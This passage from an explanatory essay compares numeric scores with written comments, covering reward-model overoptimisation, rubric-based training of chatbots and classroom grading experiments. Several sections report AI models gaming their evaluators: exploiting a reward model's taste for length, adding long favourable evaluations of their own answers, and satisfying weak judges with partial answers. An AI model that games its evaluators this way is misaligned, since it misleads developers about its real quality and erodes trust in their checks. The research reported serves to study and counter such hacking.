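where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall. Using a larger chatbot made little difference to it.

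Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and unrelated noise, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 points above average, because selection favours lucky errors as much as good answers. The same arithmetic applies to essays that people marked 75. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so with this kind of noise, optimisation raises quality by less than it raises the score, but doesn't lower it.

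For quality to fall, the score has to rate some worse answers above better ones. Gao and colleagues think this happens because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after readers lose patience. It could still rank ordinary answers very well, because they never get that long.

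Methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall, which correcting for length didn't prevent. Smaller models relied more on length.

### How far a given amount of data can be pushed

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and an optimisation budget of K, which corresponds to d² in Gao and colleagues' formula, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

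√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit, so further optimisation doesn't help, and may do harm, once K is well above log M. More data helps only if the chatbot's answers can change enough to reflect it.

The reasoning treats training as a search for the best of many answers whose quality follows a bell curve. M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of that many answers exceeds the average by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to √log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 is a 500-fold increase in data, but it raises √log M by only about 40%.

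Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. For the smallest reward model they trained, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the comparisons contained random errors. With larger models and error-free comparisons, √log M had a small but statistically clear advantage. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers also didn't train any chatbots; they only selected or reweighted answers that an existing chatbot had written.

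### Gaming a rubric

A chatbot trained on a rubric can learn to satisfy the judge applying it, though a rubric seems harder to exploit than a reward model because people can read what it rewards. In 2025, Yun He and colleagues noticed that models trained on rubrics had begun adding long, favourable evaluations of their own answers, and proposed criteria to penalise this.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem by having three stronger AI models check the training judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

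The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic but not the required point. A student who knows that a marker skims can benefit from the same mistakes.

A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical chatbot before and after training with the stronger judge. Strong AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained version gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

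The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or on whether claims were true. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. So the chatbot wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. The researchers didn't try changing the balance of the rubrics, which would be the best way to test this explanation.

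The judges in the second comparison were AI models too, so their preference for the original may not match people's. AI judges usually favour long answers, though, which should have helped the trained version. But they rated conciseness separately, and the large drop in that score may have influenced their overall ratings.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on medical rubrics and tested it on the hardest HealthBench conversations. Its score from the judge used in training rose to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Because one score fell while the other rose, the gap between the judges can't be due only to one being consistently more generous.

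Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no trick raises the score every time. Late in training, this raised the average score given by the stronger judge from 28.2% to as much as 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test. Quality still fell after the peak, but more slowly. Stopping at the peak would have worked much better, since even the science model trained without the remedy had reached 67.5%.

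Developers can't easily tell when to stop training, because the training judge's score shows no peak. A stronger judge can find the stopping point, but Yang and colleagues' cost 20 times as much to run. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper signal. The chatbot writes answers with the rubric in view, and developers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main experiments, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three checkers' scores.

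*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that deliberately plants known biases in the judge. Developers can then see how training exploits these biases and test whether their methods detect the exploitation.

### Whether a single score controls only one direction

Some researchers think these failures are unavoidable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an argument about employees that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made in 1991. The argument is that if work has more qualities than an employer measures, and effort is limited, employees will put too little effort into the qualities the employer doesn't measure.

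Suppose a student has ten hours for an essay, and the quality of the argument and of the organisation each equal the square root of the hours spent on them. If total quality is the sum of the two, the best plan is five hours on each, for a total of 4.47. Now suppose the score counts only organisation, and the student gives equal weight to the score and to total quality. Organisation then matters twice as much to the student as argument does, so the student spends eight hours on organisation and two on argument, and total quality falls to 4.24. If the student gives the score 90% of the weight, they spend only about six minutes on argument, and total quality falls to 3.46.

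Wang and Huang think the problem grows when AI systems use tools such as search engines and calculators, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 tools make 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities that developers check falls towards zero. One reply is that developers can judge the final result instead of every interaction. Checking whether a program produces the right answer, for instance, tests many interactions at once.

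Wang and Huang answer that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, however complex the model that produces it. They argue that a system can improve only in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and that all other directions are uncontrolled. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that strong optimisation pushes a model towards differences that its evaluator can't detect.

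Wang and Huang's claim is correct for any smooth score when the change to a piece of work is small. If the score is the sum of the ratings for argument and organisation, a student can trade a point of one for a point of the other without changing the score, whatever the current ratings. An essay rated 8 for argument and 2 for organisation scores the same as one rated 5 for both.

The claim fails for larger changes when the slope of the score varies. Suppose the score is argument multiplied by organisation. For an essay with 8 for argument and 2 for organisation, an extra point for organisation adds 8 to the score, while an extra point for argument adds only 2. For an essay with 2 and 8, the reverse is true. A student with ten points to divide between the two qualities who keeps improving the score will end up at 5 and 5, where the score is 25 instead of 16. A single score has therefore determined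 both qualities, because the direction of improvement changed along the way. Wang and Huang accept that when rewards aren't simple sums, their results hold only close to the point where the system settles.

Even a plain sum can control several qualities if each becomes harder to improve as more effort goes into it. In the ten-hour example, a score that weighted argument and organisation equally would lead the student to spend five hours on each, which is the best plan. Wang and Huang's model works this way, since its system maximises a single total to which many qualities contribute. Yet their reasoning about single scores implies that this total should control only one quality.

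Training uses thousands of scores, so counting the information in just one is misleading. A student who changes only an essay's organisation and gets a higher score has learned something about organisation, and can test the argument with another rewrite. AlphaZero learned many separate skills this way, with only wins and losses as feedback.

If an essay's score doesn't fall when a student invents a source, optimising the score provides no reason to avoid inventing one, however the score responds to other qualities. The damage is smaller if a quality the score ignores usually improves along with one it rewards, as careful research might improve both accuracy and argument. But if inventing a source takes less time than finding one, pressure to raise the score will favour invention. A second score helps only if it penalises invented sources, and a single score that penalised them could discourage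 invention just as well.

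## Whether written judgements keep what scores drop

A teacher who gives the street essay a 4 could also write, "Good evidence, but move your answer about ambulances next to the objection." The comment records a strength and a specific fix that the 4 leaves out, but it helps only if the student, or the AI model in training, uses it.

### Butler's experiment

Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, compared comments and grades in 12 classes of Israeli pupils aged about 11 or 12. Four classes received comments, four received grades and four received both. The pupils made words from a set of letters and thought of uses for everyday objects. Two days after the first session, they got their feedback and did similar tasks, expecting more feedback of the same kind. Three hours later, they got that feedback and did a last set of tasks, which they knew nobody would evaluate.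 Butler analysed the results of 132 pupils from the top and bottom quarters of their classes.

| Feedback | Words, first session | Words, last session | Uses, first session | Uses, last session |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comments | 14.5 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 19.6 |
| Grades | 14.8 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| Both | 14.6 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 12.1 |

Only the pupils who received comments without grades improved. They also stayed interested, rating the tasks 6.5 out of 7 at the end, compared with 4.4 for pupils who received only grades and 4.9 for those who received both.

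The comments helped pupils improve more than the grades did, even though they could carry less information. Each comment was a single sentence that praised the pupil's work and suggested one of three ways to improve it, such as finding more long words. A choice among three suggestions carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The grades ran from 40 to 99 and could carry up to 5.9 bits, but they showed pupils how they compared with their classmates, which didn't help them decide what to do differently.

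Adding a grade to a comment removes no information from it, so if pupils who get both do worse than pupils who get only the comment, the reason must be how they respond to the grade. Butler found signs that the grade drew attention away from the comment. Nearly all pupils with comments alone could recall at least part of their last comment on the uses task, but only 45% of those with both could. Of the pupils with comments alone who were told to find more short words, 87% did so. Among pupils who also had a grade, 31% did, hardly more than the 24% who found more short words after a suggestion to find long ones.

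Distraction can't be the whole explanation. Pupils who ignored their comments completely should have done as well as pupils who received only grades, but they did worse on the word task. While they expected another grade, high achievers who received only grades did as well on that task as high achievers who received only comments. Once no more grades were coming, they fell far behind (16.5 against 24.3). This looks more like a loss of motivation. Butler thinks grades make pupils focus on proving their ability instead of mastering a task. Ryan and Deci (1989), in *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation*, found the data from a similar experiment of hers interesting but disputed her use of motivation theory to explain them.

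The experiment is limited as evidence about essays because the tasks were short puzzles and it lasted only a few days. Butler also assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback but analysed the pupils as if she had assigned them one by one. With only four classes in each group, one unusual class or teacher could have affected the results.

### Comments with and without a grade

A 1958 experiment suggests that comments can help students even when they add no information beyond the grade. Thomas Guskey's Kappan article *Are comments on student work superior to grades?* describes how Ellis Page, who later built the essay-grading program that counted commas, had 74 teachers randomly divide their students' test papers into three groups. Some students got only a score and a letter grade. Others also got a fixed phrase for each grade, such as "Let's raise this grade!" for an F, and the rest got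 whatever comment the teacher wanted to write. On the next test, students with the fixed phrases did better than students with no comment, and those with free comments did best.

A phrase that depends only on the grade gives a student no information beyond the grade, so the fixed phrases presumably worked by encouraging students.

*Response to Assessment Feedback* (Lipnevich and Smith, 2008) came closer to ordinary essay grading by having 464 college students write an essay and then improve it. Detailed comments helped a great deal, most of all without a grade or praise. Adding a grade made the comments less helpful when students believed their instructor had written them, but made no difference when they believed a computer had. If the grade had merely distracted students, it should have done so in both cases, so this too suggests that it matters how students feel about being judged.

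There is also direct evidence that marks draw students' attention away from comments. *Effects of Temporary Mark Withholding on Academic Performance* (Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner, 2021) describes Mensink and King's study of 1,462 university assignments. Students opened the comments 58% of the time when they could see the mark separately, and 83% of the time when the mark was in the same file. Some students may have opened that file only to see the mark.

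Kuepper-Tetzel and Gardner tried releasing comments three days before marks in two studies. In one, 95% of students opened their comments, compared with 78% of the previous year's students, who received both together. The students who saw comments first improved by 1.4 points on a 23-point scale in their next reports, against 0.1 for the previous year. But whether students had opened their comments accounted for only about 7% of this advantage, an amount that could easily be chance. Some of the markers had also changed between the two years. In the other study, the researchers assigned students at random, and those who saw comments first improved by 2.5 points out of 20, against 0.7 for the rest. However, they had started 1.3 points lower and finished only 0.4 points higher, so much of their gain may have been a recovery from unlucky first marks.

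Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2025), in *Impact of Displaying Grades Vs. Not Displaying Grades on Academic Performance*, followed 99 pupils in four history classes in Madrid through four assignments. Everyone got written comments. Two classes saw their grades for only the first two assignments, and the other two classes saw theirs for only the last two. The table gives average grades out of 10.

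| Assignment | Classes with grades hidden | Classes with grades shown | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6.37 | 5.89 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 5.83 | 5.81 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 6.80 | 5.40 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 6.73 | 6.86 | −0.13 |

The only clear difference appeared on the third assignment, just after the classes had swapped, and was gone by the fourth. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias conclude that pupils adapt, and that the swap disturbed them more than the grades did.

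The timing also counts against distraction as the cause. The pupils who did badly on the third assignment had just received two sets of comments without grades, but their teacher had now told them they would see their next grade. The prospect of a grade seems to have affected their work before any grade could distract them from a comment.

This doesn't contradict the experiment with essay drafts. In *Should You Show the Grade?*, Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2026) consider it fairly clear that a grade on a draft weakens the effect of the comments, and they are planning a larger replication. On finished work, students can use the comments only in a later assignment on a different subject, so there is less benefit for a grade to reduce.

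Their 2025 paper also cites a 2019 review by Alison Koenka and colleagues. The review found that, in earlier experiments, students did better with comments than with grades, but no better with both than with grades alone. Few of those experiments compared both with comments alone, which would show the effect of adding a grade. According to Ohio State University, another study by Koenka found that getting a grade with comments on an important test motivated students more than getting no feedback.

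### What a critique adds to pass or fail

An AI model in training has no pride to hurt, so it offers a cleaner test of whether words help by carrying more information. Developers often train models on problems where each attempt simply passes or fails. If a model passes with probability p, the result of one attempt gives on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. Suppose a failed solution has 20 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the culprit. A critique that names the wrong step gives 4.3 bits, and one that explains how to fix it gives more.

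Scores are least useful on hard problems. One common training method has a model attempt the same problem several times, then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing. A critique can still point it towards a solution. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) notes that critiques help mainly when the first attempt fails.

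Critiques of different faults can also be reduced to the same high score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the example of "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos", which might both become a reward of 0.8, although the first answer needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

*More Than a Score* (2026) distinguishes systems that use critiques only to revise a particular answer from those that learn from them permanently. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) describes a system of the second kind, in which the model attempts a problem, revises its attempt using a critique, and trains on both versions. Across eight reasoning tasks, this consistently beat training on scores alone. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that combines critiques with comparisons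 between the model's own attempts, and uses both to repair the failed ones. It reports that the model then finds good answers much more efficiently.

These gains may not all come from replacing numbers with words. A critic that has more knowledge than the model also passes some of it on, and each revision gives the model another attempt at the problem. Longer feedback isn't necessarily more informative either, since the model learns nothing from a critic that responds to every attempt with "be clearer".

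### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually train them only on whether they choose the answer that people preferred. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that a model can get this right half the time by guessing. Bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in mathematics, but it often does when there are only two options to choose from.

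One study compared models' critiques with critiques that people had written of the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where it chose the right answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. In one example, a model preferred the right account of the French Revolution for its structure and called both accounts accurate, although the other contained historical errors. However, a critique counted as flawed if it didn't resemble the human one, so a model could have been marked down for noticing a real fault that the person had missed.

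Wang and colleagues then rewarded models for giving the same main reasons as people. Another AI model lists the main points in both critiques and counts the matches. The similarity is

2 × matching points / (points in the model's critique + points in the human critique)

If the model makes five points, the person makes four and three match, the similarity is 6/9, or 0.67. Extra points that don't match lower the similarity. If the measure counted only how many of the person's points the model covered, the model could raise its score by listing every fault it could think of.

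The model gets 0 for choosing the wrong answer and 1 for choosing the right one, plus a bonus if it chooses correctly and its critique's similarity to the human critique is above 0.5. A paragraph of human criticism therefore adds only one yes-or-no signal to the reward. If a model chooses correctly 70% of the time and 30% of its correct choices have critiques too flawed to earn the bonus, the reward carries an average of 1.5 bits per attempt, compared with 0.88 without the bonus.

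Even this small addition helped. Wang and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same settings, and gave only one of them the bonus. The model with the bonus picked the better answer 64.8% of the time, averaged over seven tests, against 61.6% for the other. They also used critique-trained and choice-trained reward models to train chatbots. Four AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the critique-trained model in 52% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39%, with the rest tied. The preferred chatbot's answers were shorter, so the judges' liking for length can't explain the result.

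The bonus made each training step 26% slower for the small model and 17% slower for one with 32 billion parameters. Human critiques are also expensive. Wang and colleagues had them for only part of their data, so they trained another model to predict the bonus for the rest. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

A judge that writes critiques isn't always better than one that gives only a number. Three ordinary reward models with eight billion parameters each scored between 65.7% and 68.7% on the same tests, all above the small critique-trained model. The larger critique-trained model scored 73.0%, while an ordinary model with 70 billion parameters scored 71.8%. These models had different starting points and training data, so this comparison is much less informative than the comparison with and without the bonus.

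### Reasons that people can edit

A choice between two works doesn't reveal which of their differences mattered. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) try to find out by showing a language model many pairs of options and asking why someone might choose each one. Their method groups the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as emotional depth for films or conciseness for chatbot answers, and works out where every option falls on each. The language model supplies the reasons, and people only edit what the method infers about their preferences.

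Suppose an editor chooses the street essay over the memoir. The method might infer that she likes evidence and dislikes emotional writing. She can correct the second inference if she enjoyed the memoir's feeling and simply wanted something on traffic. The method then looks for weights that make this total as small as possible:

misfit to her choices + (λ/2) Σ wₖ² + (μ/2) Σ (wₖ − eₖ)²

Here wₖ is the weight on dimension k and eₖ is the weight inferred from her edits. The middle term penalises extreme weights, and a larger μ makes the edits count for more.

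Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, with 20 choices each. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the method's accuracy in predicting choices it had not been given.

| Change | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---:|---:|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Named dimensions, plus confirming or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
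| Named dimensions, plus adjusting the strength of inferences | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The last two rows compare named dimensions with and without edits. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also predicted choices at least as well as the ten that captured the most variation between the options. Making the dimensions readable therefore did not reduce accuracy. The edits helped most after only a few choices, when the method had little other information.

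The people who confirmed or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the summaries based on their edits, although those summaries predicted their choices no better. Someone's agreement with a description of their taste is therefore poor evidence that the description is accurate. The shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings would probably have endorsed a summary that left it out.

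Fifteen named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers, while ten dimensions captured 15% of the variation between films. Much of the remaining variation between answers may not matter to anyone, so the 6% figure doesn't show that the dimensions miss most of people's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues haven't yet tested the dimensions on people choosing between chatbot answers.

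### Turning words back into a decision

Both of these systems turn words into numbers. Wang and colleagues reduce a critique to a bonus, and Wojtowicz and colleagues turn reasons into ten weights. The ten weights are a short list of scores with better labels, and they can miss an unexpected quality just as a rubric can. A comment can mention such a quality, but a college still has to admit or reject the student, and training still has to make some answers more likely than others.

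A written reason may also have little to do with the judgement. A reward model trained with a bonus for matching people's critiques learns to write what people would write, but it may not choose for those reasons. It could always choose the longer answer, then criticise the shorter one for an error. Developers could check by correcting the error and seeing whether the choice changes.

Comments are also hard to combine and compare. A college can quickly average nine graders' ratings, but someone has to read their comments and decide what to do when one grader praises the opening that another wants to cut. A developer who replaces the two 0.8s with "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" knows how to improve both answers, but still has to decide whether redundancy is worse than typos before training can favour either answer.
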